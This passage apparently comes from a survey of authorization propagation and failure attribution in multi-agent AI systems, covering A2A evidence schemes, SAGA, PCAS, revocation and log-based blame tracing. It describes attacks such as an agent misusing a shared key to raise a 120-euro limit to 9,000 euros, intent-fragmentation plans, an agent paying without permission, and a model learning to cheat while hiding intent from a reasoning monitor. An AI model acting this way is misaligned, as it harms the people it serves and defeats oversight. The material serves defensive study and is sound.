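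Each onward call in A2A is a new request. If a patient's agent sends a claim to a hospital's agent, which then contacts an insurer's agent, the insurer's direct caller is the hospital's agent. The insurer can verify the hospital agent's identity and still not know what the patient agreed to.

### Four agents and four configurations

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska built a version of this chain at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, 2026). A Reimbursement Client starts the request. The Patient Agent writes an authorization that states the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the insurance coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. The Hospital Agent validates the claim and sends it to the Insurance Agent, which makes the final decision.

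The researchers ran the same claim through four configurations, each of which adds something to the one before:

- **Baseline (C0)** uses A2A messages without the added security checks.
- **Caller context (C1)** adds a signed description of the direct caller, in the format of an A2A extension called Secure Passport. The receiver checks the signature and whether this is the caller it expects.
- **Authorization evidence (C2)** adds a record that travels along the whole chain and describes what the Patient Agent authorized.
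- **Signed requests (C3)** adds a new signed envelope at each hop. It names the sender and the receiver and contains hashes of the request's text and of the security-relevant data attached to it.

The evidence in C2 has this form:

*E* = (origin, H(*C*), H(*A*), *D*, issue time, expiry time, *n*, version)

code = HMAC(*K*, *E*)

H is a hash function, *C* is the context of the agent where the workflow began, *A* is the authorization, *D* is the delegation path and *n* is a random number that the system accepts only once. *K* is a secret key shared by all components that create or check the evidence. The Insurance Agent hashes the authorization it received and compares the result with H(*A*). If someone without the key changes the amount, the two hashes no longer match.

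C2 and C3 serve different purposes. Signed requests alone would let the Insurance Agent confirm how much the Hospital Agent had asked for, but not whether that amount was within the patient's limit. The evidence alone would show the limit but not who had sent the request, because anyone who copied the evidence could attach it to their own request.

The same distinction applies to replay, in which someone resends a genuine old message. Requests and authorizations have separate one-time numbers. Suppose the Hospital Agent resubmits an accepted claim in a newly signed request. The request's number is new, but the authorization's number has already been used, so the Insurance Agent rejects the claim.

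The evidence is weakest at the human end of the chain. The client's delegation to the Patient Agent is only a symbolic entry in the path, so the cryptographic evidence starts with what the Patient Agent wrote.

### Fourteen rejections out of fifteen

All four configurations completed the ordinary claim. Donno and colleagues then tried fifteen attacks, some on complete requests and some on a single check:

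| What the attacker did | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posed as another sender | 1 | Rejected, because the signature did not match |
| Changed the request text, caller context or attached evidence | 3 | Rejected, because a signed hash did not match |
| Changed the amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment or action | 5 | Rejected, because the authorization's hash did not match |
| Added an unexpected participant or changed the final destination | 2 | Rejected, because the path was wrong |
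| Widened the scope of a delegation | 1 | Accepted |
| Replayed a request or an authorization | 2 | Rejected, because its number had already been used |
| Used an expired authorization | 1 | Rejected |

Donno and colleagues also ran the ordinary claim 100 times in each of the four configurations, and the system accepted all 400 runs. They repeated five attacks, not including the widened scope, 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 runs. They caution that these repetitions show consistent behaviour on the tested inputs and do not estimate how often the system would detect attacks in general.

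The protections cost a few milliseconds and made the message more than seven times as large:

| Configuration | Median time | 95th percentile | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.02 ms | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| With caller context | 1.09 ms | 1.47 ms | 996 bytes |
| With authorization evidence | 3.00 ms | 5.90 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| With signed requests | 5.11 ms | 13.21 ms | 3,870 bytes |

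The authorization evidence accounts for almost half of the final 3.87 kilobytes. The times don't include networking, storage or communication between separate processes, so a deployed system would be slower.

### The right agents with the wrong permissions

In the attack that succeeded, the researchers added "approve_reimbursement" to the permissions that the Patient Agent had passed to the Hospital Agent. Approving the claim is the Insurance Agent's job. The path check nevertheless accepted the change, because it looks only at whether the expected agents appear in the expected order and whether the path ends at the right place. It never compares the permissions at one handover with those at the next. A path can therefore pass the check even if this condition fails:

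Scope*ᵢ*₊₁ ⊆ Scope*ᵢ*

This is attenuation, which requires the later scope to lie within the earlier one. In the flight example, a check that only confirmed the request's path from the user's agent through the agency's to the airline's would not detect that "search" had become "book".

Donno and colleagues tested the path check on its own here. In the complete system, an outsider who widened the scope would also invalidate the HMAC, so only someone with the key could carry out the attack. The missing comparison would be easy to add for a short list of named actions.

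### From 120 to 9,000 euros

A separate experiment tested an attacker who does have the key. The Hospital Agent needs it for honest work, because it has to add its own handover to the path and then recompute the code. The researchers had it misuse this access in four steps:

1. It changed the maximum amount in the authorization from 120 to 9,000 euros.
2. It computed a new hash of the changed authorization and put it into the evidence.
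3. It added its usual handover to the Insurance Agent, which also produced a new HMAC code for the evidence.
4. It created a new caller context and a new request, and signed both with its own genuine key.

The result passed every check, including those in the Insurance Agent's own application.

As with macaroons, anyone who can check the code can also forge it. If the patient, the hospital and the insurer shared one rubber stamp, the imprint on a form would likewise show only that someone with access to the stamp had used it. Donno and colleagues put the point as two statements:

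- If the code is valid, a holder of *K* produced it.
- If the code is valid, it does *not* follow that the authorization is unchanged since the Patient Agent wrote it.

This would make a dispute hard to settle. The insurer would have a valid authorization for 9,000 euros that listed the Patient Agent as its origin. The Hospital Agent's signature would prove that it sent that figure, but the hospital could claim that the authorization already contained the figure when it arrived. The best evidence against the hospital would be the Patient Agent's original signed request, since that signature covers the authorization with the 120-euro limit. But the request went to the hospital, which would have no reason to produce it. The patient could offer a copy, though the insurer might suspect that the Patient Agent signed it after the dispute began.

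Donno and colleagues suggest three kinds of repair:

- **Keep the originator's signature.** The Patient Agent would sign the 120-euro limit with its private key, and the signature would travel with the claim. The Hospital Agent could check it but not produce one for 9,000 euros. The Patient Agent already has a suitable key, which it uses to sign requests.
- **Have each agent sign its own handover.** The Insurance Agent would then see 120 euros over one signature and 9,000 over the next. It would know who had raised the limit, provided that it compared the two.
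- **Use a credential that holders can only narrow**, such as a macaroon. Donno and colleagues also mention Lineage, a protocol in which the server that holds the resource controls the delegation chain and stops the scope from growing.

All of these need more work on credentials, key management or policies, and the experiment tested none of them. The first two show where the limit came from, but an agent must still compare scopes to stop a signed handover from widening the scope.

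### What the experiment left out

The health data were synthetic, and the prototype ran on one Windows computer. The four participants knew the path in advance, and no language model chose whom to call. This makes the path check look stronger than it would be in the flight example, where nobody has a list of expected participants to compare with the path.

The researchers also set up the keys beforehand and left out revocation. If an insurer caught the Hospital Agent forging limits, the insurer could stop trusting that agent's signing key, but the agent could still produce valid evidence until everyone replaced the shared key. Used one-time numbers were kept only in memory, so a restart would erase them, and an agent could then accept an old message again if the message had not expired. The tests did not cover two copies of a message arriving at the same moment.

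### SAGA and permission to make contact

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, tested a different architecture, with agents that did run on language models. It appeared at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference. SAGA relies on a central service called the Provider:

1. A user proves to the Provider that they are a real person and registers their agents.
2. The user gives each agent a contact policy, which lists who may contact it. For example, a rule can let any email agent from one company obtain up to 10 one-time keys.
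3. An agent that wants to contact another asks the Provider, which checks the policy and hands over one of these keys.
4. The two agents use the key to set up an encrypted token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. They then communicate directly until the token runs out.

In the reimbursement case, SAGA would control whether and how often the Hospital Agent may contact the Insurance Agent. It would not pass the patient's 120-euro limit along the chain, so a Hospital Agent allowed to make contact could still request 9,000 euros. Donno and colleagues therefore credit SAGA with authenticating requests but not with preserving the originator's authority over several handovers.

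Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack. SAGA blocked seven, including expired tokens, tokens stolen from other agents and attempts by an agent to register copies of itself. The eighth attacker had a valid token, and SAGA let it communicate until the token expired or reached its request limit. The dishonest Hospital Agent most closely matches this attacker, so SAGA would limit how long it could act but not what it could ask for.

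Working together, the agents in that study scheduled a meeting, compiled an expense report and wrote a blog post. Without SAGA, the tasks took between 28 seconds and six minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language models. SAGA added an estimated 0.165 seconds, or at most 0.6 per cent. The estimate assumes agents in Asia and Europe and a Provider on the US west coast, and uses measured internet delays between such places. The 5.11 milliseconds in the reimbursement experiment does not include these delays.

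SAGA also provides the revocation that the reimbursement prototype lacks, since users can deactivate their own agents and block other people's. But only people can register agents, so if an agent starts a copy of itself, the copy has to use the original's identity and keys. The recipient of a request then cannot tell which of them made it.

The whole design depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) presents a version that can withstand a partly compromised Provider, but that version handled only about 1 per cent as many of the most common requests as the original.

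## A due-diligence task: when every step is permitted and the result is not

The dishonest Hospital Agent had to raise a limit from 120 to 9,000 euros, and anyone who compared the two figures could have caught it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a case from due diligence, the examination of a company before someone buys it. In this case, nobody forges a credential or tricks an agent, but the recipient can still get a result they should not have.

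### Four participants and a missing memo

An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could materially change the company's valuation. An orchestrator splits the request into three searches, one each for financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memo. A retrieval agent can access the deal room, the shared store of documents for the sale, but not the committee's restricted workspace, where the memo is kept. The memo describes a contingent liability, a debt that falls due only if something else happens, such as losing a lawsuit. A synthesis agent combines the results and sends the analyst a summary.

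| Step | What the system has to decide |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator assigns the searches | May it delegate the search for the memo, or only the other two? |
| The retrieval agent reads the files | It may read each collection in the deal room, but may it bring them together for another agent? |
| The synthesis agent combines them | Is the delegated scope intact, and is the authority behind each document still current? |
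| The analyst receives the summary | May the analyst see the combined result, and does it disclose that something is missing? |

If the system correctly refuses access to the memo but the summary doesn't mention the gap, the analyst may overvalue the company. Tallam thinks the analyst may be entitled to a partial result, but not to one that looks complete. However, a note saying "contingent-liability memo: access denied" would reveal that such a memo exists. "Some sources were unavailable" reveals less but is less useful, so someone has to decide how much the analyst may know about the gap.

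### Permitted pieces, forbidden combinations

Suppose the accounts in the deal room show that the company set aside 12 million euros in March, and a legal annex shows that only one lawsuit began that month. The retrieval agent is allowed to read both. Together they suggest what the company expects the lawsuit to cost, which could be exactly the figure in the memo. An analyst with access to the deal room could work this out by hand, but would first have to find the two entries among thousands of pages.

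Tallam calls this problem aggregation inference and considers it unsolved in general. Surapani and colleagues compare it to an old problem with statistical databases, where several harmless queries can together reveal one person's data. Database designers can add small random errors to the answers, but such errors would make a legal annex useless.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) gives an example in which one agent links customer numbers to names, another holds purchase records and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can find that a customer named John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and conclude that he is worried about his heart. That conclusion could affect John even if he bought them for his father.

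Permitted steps can also combine to produce a forbidden result. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, tested whether one ordinary-sounding request from an employee could lead an orchestrator to plan steps that were each acceptable but together broke company policy. In one scenario, a request to give the board live customer figures produced a plan that would have sent personal data outside the company without the required approval. The attack succeeded in 10 of 14 business scenarios.

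The study used small models in a simulated company, and its definition of success affects the results. A scenario counted as a success only if a checker that reads the whole plan called it unsafe, so unsurprisingly this checker helped catch all ten. Ahad and colleagues argue that no check on individual steps can close the gap, but when they asked another language model to look for violations in single steps, it found one in all 14 scenarios. The filters that missed the attacks mostly look for things like toxic language, so the study is better evidence against those filters than against checking individual steps.

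### Rules about what may be combined

One remedy is to list actions that may not occur together. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the system records which types of action the agents have taken in a session and blocks any that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading confidential files and then sending external email. If every prohibited outcome requires at least one pair of actions on the list, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome.

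This guarantee needs a complete list that does not change during the session. The system must also check actions one at a time, or two sub-agents could each pass the check before either action appears in the history. The history covers only one session, so a user might get around the check by doing half the job today and half tomorrow. In the due-diligence case both actions are reads, so the list would have to distinguish between kinds of document.

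*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system that instead tracks the flow of information. PCAS builds a graph that links each message, tool call and result to those that depend on it. Before an agent acts, a monitor outside the language model traces everything the action depends on and checks it against written rules. A rule could block any message to the analyst that depends on both the March accounts and the list of lawsuits, even if the information had passed through three agents. An ordinary log would show that the synthesis agent wrote the summary after someone read the accounts, but not whether the agent used them.

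PCAS raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent on customer-service tasks, with no violations while the monitor was running. The agents therefore appear to have failed the remaining 7 per cent for other reasons, such as not finding a permitted alternative after a refusal. These figures cover six selected tasks, with 90 trials in each condition. A later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, covers a much wider set and reports that success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. The gains were smaller largely because the monitor had nothing to block in most of these tasks.

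The monitor also enforces only the rules it has, so someone would have to realise beforehand that the accounts and the list of lawsuits together reveal too much. In one of the later tests, the monitor covered the agents' tool calls but not their final written answers, and the purpose of a due-diligence task is to produce a written answer.

### When authority ends before the work does

Permissions can change while agents are working. Tallam distinguishes three times a system can check them: when the job starts, at each access, and before it delivers the result. Suppose the job starts at 9:00 and the retrieval agent reads one legal annex at 9:05. The seller withdraws access to all annexes at 9:10. The agent tries to read a second annex at 9:15, and the summary is ready at 9:30.

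| When the system checks | Second annex, 9:15 | Summary, 9:30 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start only | The agent reads it | Goes out with material from both |
| At each access only | The system refuses | Goes out with material from the first |
| Before delivery only | The agent reads it | The system withholds it |
| At each access and before delivery | The system refuses | The system withholds it |

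Checking at the start adds little overhead but misses the withdrawal. Checking at each access can make a job fail halfway, and checking before delivery can waste all the work. Withholding the summary may also be too strict, since an analyst who had read the first annex personally at 9:05 would still remember it. Tallam regards the choice as a matter of governance. Checking before delivery requires something like the PCAS graph to identify which documents contributed to the summary. An investigator would also need a dated record of the withdrawal, which the auditing draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz provides for.

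Withdrawing authority from a whole chain is harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents may keep running unnoticed after an operator stops the agent that launched them, and recommends passing the stop signal down. But the signal may not reach everywhere it needs to. In an example from *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), eight gateways between agents and tools each keep a copy of an agent's authority. After the revocation, four of them still have the old copy, and the agent can still change files and databases through them. An administrator who sees "revocation received" therefore can't assume the agent has stopped.

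A sub-agent may also have authority from several sources. *VERA* (2026) considers specialists that work for more than one orchestrator. If the retrieval agent serves two acquisitions and the first deal collapses, it should lose access to the first deal room but keep access to the second. Revoking everything below the first orchestrator could stop both jobs. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), this revocation can also miss a message, reservation or prepared database change that an agent has already handed to another system.

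### Expiry times and use limits

Many of the tokens in earlier sections rely on short lifetimes to limit the damage. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that this suits people better than programs. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, starts from a simple product. If a service learns of a revocation only when the token expires, the number of unauthorized actions can reach

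*v* × *T*

where *v* is the agent's speed in actions per second and *T* is the token's lifetime in seconds. Parakhin's alternative is a token that works *n* times, after which the agent must ask the issuer for a new one. If the agent has used it *k* times before the revocation, it has *n* − *k* uses left, which can never exceed *n*, however fast the agent is.

Suppose the issuer revokes a token immediately after issuing it. The table compares a token with a lifetime of 60 seconds, one with a limit of 50 uses, and one with both.

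| Speed | 60 seconds | 50 uses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action every two seconds | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| One action per second | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 actions per second | 6,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 actions per second | 600,000 | 50 | 50 |

The use limit is stricter than the expiry time above 50/60, or about 0.83, actions per second, and the expiry time is stricter below that rate. A token with both limits is always bound by the stricter one. AgentCap's banking token already has both, since it lasts 30 seconds and works once.

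How much this matters depends on how fast agents act. An agent that consults a language model before every action may take seconds for each one. High speeds are more plausible when an agent writes a script that repeats a request, or when many sub-agents share a token.

In Parakhin's simulations, an agent that made 100 requests per unit of time carried out 6,000 unauthorized operations with an expiring token and 50 with a use limit, as the formulas predict. In a simulated bank with slower agents, the use limit did no better, averaging 32.3 unauthorized operations against 29.9 for expiry. Parakhin also reports a 184-fold improvement in a third scenario, but that simulation ran for 300 units of time and the expiring token lasted 3,000, so it never expired. Tallam concludes from this work that time-based revocation is "architecturally wrong for autonomous agents", which goes further than the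 bank result supports.

The bound of *n* also depends on several conditions:

- **Someone other than the agent must keep the count.** If eight gateways each allowed 50 uses without comparing notes, the agent would have 400.
- **The limit applies to each grant separately.** Twenty sub-agents with 50 uses each could make 1,000 unauthorized requests.
- **The uses must be roughly equal in importance.** Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging *n* actions, and deleting a database takes only one.
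- **The damage must end when access does.** An agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after the revocation.

A smaller *n* also means more renewals. In Parakhin's model, 2 per cent of operations need a renewal when *n* is 50, and 10 per cent when *n* is 10.

### Passing warnings up and down the chain

Revocation assumes that somebody has decided to withdraw authority. Often there is only a warning, for example that an agent has read a suspicious file. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the authority an agent received by delegation, *D*, from what it may use at time *t*, *E*(*t*). A warning can shrink *E*(*t*) without changing the agent's credentials, and a recovery can restore it, but always within the original grant:

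*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*

In their example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which may read and write a file. Under the policy, A's condition is relevant to writing but not to reading.

| What the monitor reports | What happens to C's access |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | C can read and write |
| A may be compromised | C can read but not write |
| The report on A is missing or out of date | C cannot write |
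| C has taken in untrusted content | C's branch goes into a restricted "jail" mode and cannot write |
| An agent outside this chain is compromised | Nothing changes |

Warnings about a sub-agent also reach the agents above it. If the retrieval agent opened a deal-room file with hidden instructions, the system would reassess what the orchestrator may do for this summary, but the orchestrator could continue its work on another acquisition. This is less disruptive than revoking everything connected to the affected agent.

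Khan and Syed report no experiments. Their guarantees follow from their definition of *E*(*t*) and depend on the monitor's reports being accurate and arriving in time. The model cannot call back an action already under way. It also blocks an action when a required report is out of date, so a broken monitor can stop legitimate work.

### Seven requirements and three software faults

Tallam does not propose a complete system but lists seven things that one would need:

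1. Agents have their own identities and limited permissions.
2. Every delegation is explicit, limited and open to audit.
3. The system checks authority each time an agent retrieves data.
4. It can restrict which sources a person may receive in combination, and enforces this before delivery.
5. One self-contained record covers the whole workflow's authorization history.
6. The organisation decides when checks take place, instead of accepting a software default.
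7. After a violation, investigators can find every result that drew on the unauthorized data.

Tallam finds no existing framework that meets all seven. Attenuating tokens help with the second, and PCAS helps with the third and fifth, but nobody has shown that such parts work together without creating new faults.

To show that the requirements matter in practice, Tallam describes three faults in a company's AI platform, none of which involved an attacker. In the first, a login gateway failed to tie a user's session to a particular workspace and silently gave the session wider access. In the second, the software reported that a user had entered a workspace when the step that limited their access had failed, so the audit record showed a delegation that had never happened. In the third, add-on agents could present valid credentials although nothing proved that their software was genuine. Engineers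 fixed the first two by making the request fail whenever the limit could not be set, and the third by building the agents from verified components.

The second fault is the most useful for tracing authority because it shows that a log can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. But all three faults come from one unnamed platform, and none involved combining permitted sources, so they do not show how often that problem occurs. Tallam works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to companies, and cites six self-authored working drafts to support the argument.

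### What checking every step costs

The main objection to constant checks is that they take time and may stop legitimate work, though the time is the smaller problem. With 32 agents running at once, the later version of PCAS took a median of 0.72 milliseconds per check, and most of the delay came from agents retrying after a refusal. In a test on drug-safety research, the monitor prevented every unapproved use of a government database; without it, there were 40 in 15 runs. The monitor lengthened the average run from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and all the answers were correct with or without it.

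Refusals can reduce task completion much more. On AgentDojo, without any attack, an agent with only a basic defence completed 83.7 per cent of its tasks. It completed 62.5 per cent with Palumbo and colleagues' rules about where information came from, and 33.2 per cent with a stricter set that blocked important actions after any contact with untrusted content. Both sets cut successful attacks from 14.1 per cent to below 1 per cent. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found a similar trade-off, in which safeguards meant to stop agents from working out who anonymous people were could also make the agents worse at legitimate tasks.

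Tallam compares constant authorization checks to the encryption of web traffic. Websites once encrypted only sensitive pages, but now encrypt everything because deciding case by case was more work. The comparison works for the time each check takes but not for refusals, because encrypting traffic doesn't require judging whether a request is legitimate. If the system refused to combine the accounts with the legal annexes, an analyst with a deadline could download both and paste them into a chatbot, which would bypass the restriction and leave the company with no record of the combination.

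## Finding the responsible agent from a transcript

When a company doesn't record how its agents delegate work to each other, an investigator may later have only the conversation log. Failure attribution is the attempt to work out from that log which agent caused a job to fail, and at which step. Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it.

### The Who&When dataset

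*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) began this line of work with Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

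Three specialists spent 84 hours labelling the logs. For each log, they named the agent at fault, identified the step where it made the mistake, and explained the mistake. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

What they looked for was the "decisive error". Let *Z* be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

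*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

where *τ*′ is the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the label. The specialists judged this by reading the logs, so a label records what they thought would have happened.

Zhang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways:

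- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Reading the whole transcript at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Reading it step by step was best for identifying the step, with 14.2 per cent. The all-at-once method found the right step in only 8.7 per cent of cases, below the 11.6 per cent average expected from random guessing.

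The results were more useful when combined across logs. All three methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made the most decisive errors, so a developer would know what to fix first. But a customer with one wrong ticket needs to know which agent was responsible in a single log.

### Scores in late 2026

Newer models and methods do much better, but they still miss the decisive step in about half of the Who&When logs. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores here with *DeFA*, a method that first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one log, a web agent retrieves a correct table of films at step 12, an assistant overlooks a film in it while comparing two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five shared films instead of six. DeFA follows the links back from the wrong answer and identifies step 16 as the decisive step,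 as the specialists did.

Luo, Ling and Fang's *CoLFA* (2026) uses handovers and repeated content to select the steps that a model should read closely. They also tested it on LongRCA, a newer dataset of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps.

| Method and model | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | Who&When | 32.1% | 14.2% |
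| All at once, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The 2025 averages give short and long logs equal weight, while the later Who&When figures pool all 184 logs, about two-thirds of which are short. Pooled the same way, the 14.2 per cent would be about 16, so most of the improvement is real. For Who&When, Luo and colleagues also gave the model the correct answer to the original question, and an investigator may not have that answer. They did not for LongRCA, where the model found the right step only 36.2 per cent of the time, even allowing for an error of up to five steps.

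A stronger model alone doesn't close the gap. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic directly. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of short logs and 25 to 39 per cent of long ones, though the test set appears, from the percentages, to have had only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The method also makes a large difference. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 2 of the 58 long Who&When logs when it read each log all at once, and in 21 with a method that examines suspicious steps more closely.

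Other researchers train a model specifically to find the responsible agent. *AgenTracer* (2025) made its training data by planting errors in runs and replaying failed runs with changes. Its small model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18 per cent on Who&When. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a log. They report that their method was the most accurate of those they compared on four datasets.

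These tools are already useful for repairs. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that improves agents' written instructions, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. A developer can try a repair and discard it if it doesn't help, but a company that pays compensation based on a wrong diagnosis may not get the money back.

### When experts disagree about the culprit

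All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about who was at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three and 56.1 per cent by only one. One expert might object to an agent searching the web before trying to write code, while another finds either order acceptable.

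In and colleagues are partly right to conclude that models looked bad at this task because the datasets accept only one answer. A model can lose a point for naming a step that a competent expert would also have named. But their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing the worst one. On their own ranking measure, where 1 is a perfect match with the experts, the best single model scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, against 0.13 for random guessing.

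Agreement also depends on the logs being annotated. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement among three annotators was 0.91 for logs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for coding logs that averaged 120 steps, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Some of the difficulty arises because the Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not the instructions and context they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 failures with full records, and when they removed the inputs and the system description, accuracy in identifying the step at fault fell from 30 to 17 per cent. Codex's encrypted instructions would leave an investigator with a similar gap.

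Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent, because the run could still have recovered. Suppose the user's agent leaves out the 300-euro limit, and the agency's agent is instructed to confirm every customer's budget but doesn't. Zhang and colleagues would blame the user's agent, while Chen and colleagues would blame the agency's. Both rules also assign blame to a single agent, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that some failures emerge from several agents together and have no single origin.

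### Planted errors and shortcuts

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by planting an error themselves, so they know where it is. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original dataset, is built this way. DeFA scores much higher on a selection of Who&When Pro's text logs, at 85.4 per cent for identifying the agent and 80.3 per cent for the step.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can be easy to locate from a log's format alone. In logs from one text-game agent, the written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these logs, found it 58.8 per cent of the time.

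Models trained on these labels scored 99.7 per cent or more. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most 9. DeFA was not trained on the labels, so this is a bigger worry for trained tracers.

It also bears on a claim by Zheng and colleagues that small models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. For one model, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3 per cent of short logs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations found it in 47.6 per cent. The classifier may have detected information missing from the model's answers, or it may have learned regularities in the labels. When Xu and Gao tested a similar classifier on another dataset, it found 77.8 per cent of planted errors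 but only 30.9 per cent of natural ones.

In natural and planted errors of this kind, no agent is trying to avoid blame. The dishonest Hospital Agent that changed 120 euros to 9,000 would have produced an orderly log and an approved claim. If a little added text can accidentally mislead a trained tracer, an agent that writes part of the log could presumably mislead it on purpose.

### The agent that caused the failure and the agent that lacked authority

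Even a perfect tracer would answer a different question from the one about authority. Suppose the user's agent has permission to send booking requests, and the agency's agent has permission to search and reserve but not to pay. The run goes like this:

1. The user's agent asks the agency for "a flight to Rome on Friday" and leaves out the 300-euro limit.
2. The agency's agent picks a business-class seat for 2,400 euros and pays with a card it has stored from an earlier trip.
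3. The airline's agent issues the ticket.

The earliest decisive error is in step 1. If the user's agent had included the limit, the agency's agent would have chosen a 280-euro economy seat, and the user would have been content. But it would still have paid without permission:

| | What happened | With step 1 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Business class, 2,400 euros | Economy, 280 euros |
| Does the run count as a failure? | Yes | No |
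| Did the agency's agent exceed its authority? | Yes | Yes |

Failure attribution would identify the user's agent, even though that agent acted within its permissions. The corrected run would not appear in a dataset like Who&When, because Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs. An overseer who investigates only failures will miss every unauthorized act that turns out well.

To find the breach in step 2, an investigator needs to know what the agency's agent had permission to do, and the log may not contain it. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a general version of this. If no entry in a log depends on which delegation an action belonged to, the same log fits more than one assignment of actions to delegations. For example, if the agency's agent serves two customers at once, and one of them allows business class, a bare entry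 for a 2,400-euro purchase could belong to either. (The example in their paper does not work, because the two assignments it compares turn out to be identical, but the proof does not depend on it.)

The result is close to true by definition, and a conversation log often contains additional evidence, such as a customer's name in a message. But if an agent wrote the name, it is only that agent's claim. Mishra and Sharad propose instead that a gateway attach a delegation identifier to each action as it happens. The identifier would establish which customer the purchase was for, but not whether the customer wanted it.

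A transcript also may not show which act caused the harm. *AUDITA* (2026) includes test cases in which two runs leave identical transcripts, but an act that caused the harm in one run had no effect in the other.

### Asking the agent why

An investigator could also ask the agency's agent why it bought business class, but the agent would write its answer after the event, probably based on the same log. The reasoning that many models write before they act is better evidence because it dates from the time of the decision, but it can leave out what influenced the decision.

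*Lie to Me* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles that came with hints. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A reader who saw it acknowledge the harmful hints might well have trusted it to acknowledge the helpful ones too. The experiment tested one model on puzzles, so the rates may be quite different for agents that book flights. But if a note that the customer "has flown business before" had swayed the agency's agent, the agent might discuss departure times and seat availability in its reasoning without mentioning the note.

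*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers a reason for such gaps. Developers accepted written reasoning because it helps models get more answers right, which it can do without describing how the model reached its answer. Training against bad reasoning can widen these gaps. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which a second model monitored the first one's reasoning for signs of cheating. Under too much training pressure, the first model learned to cheat without revealing its intent in its reasoning.

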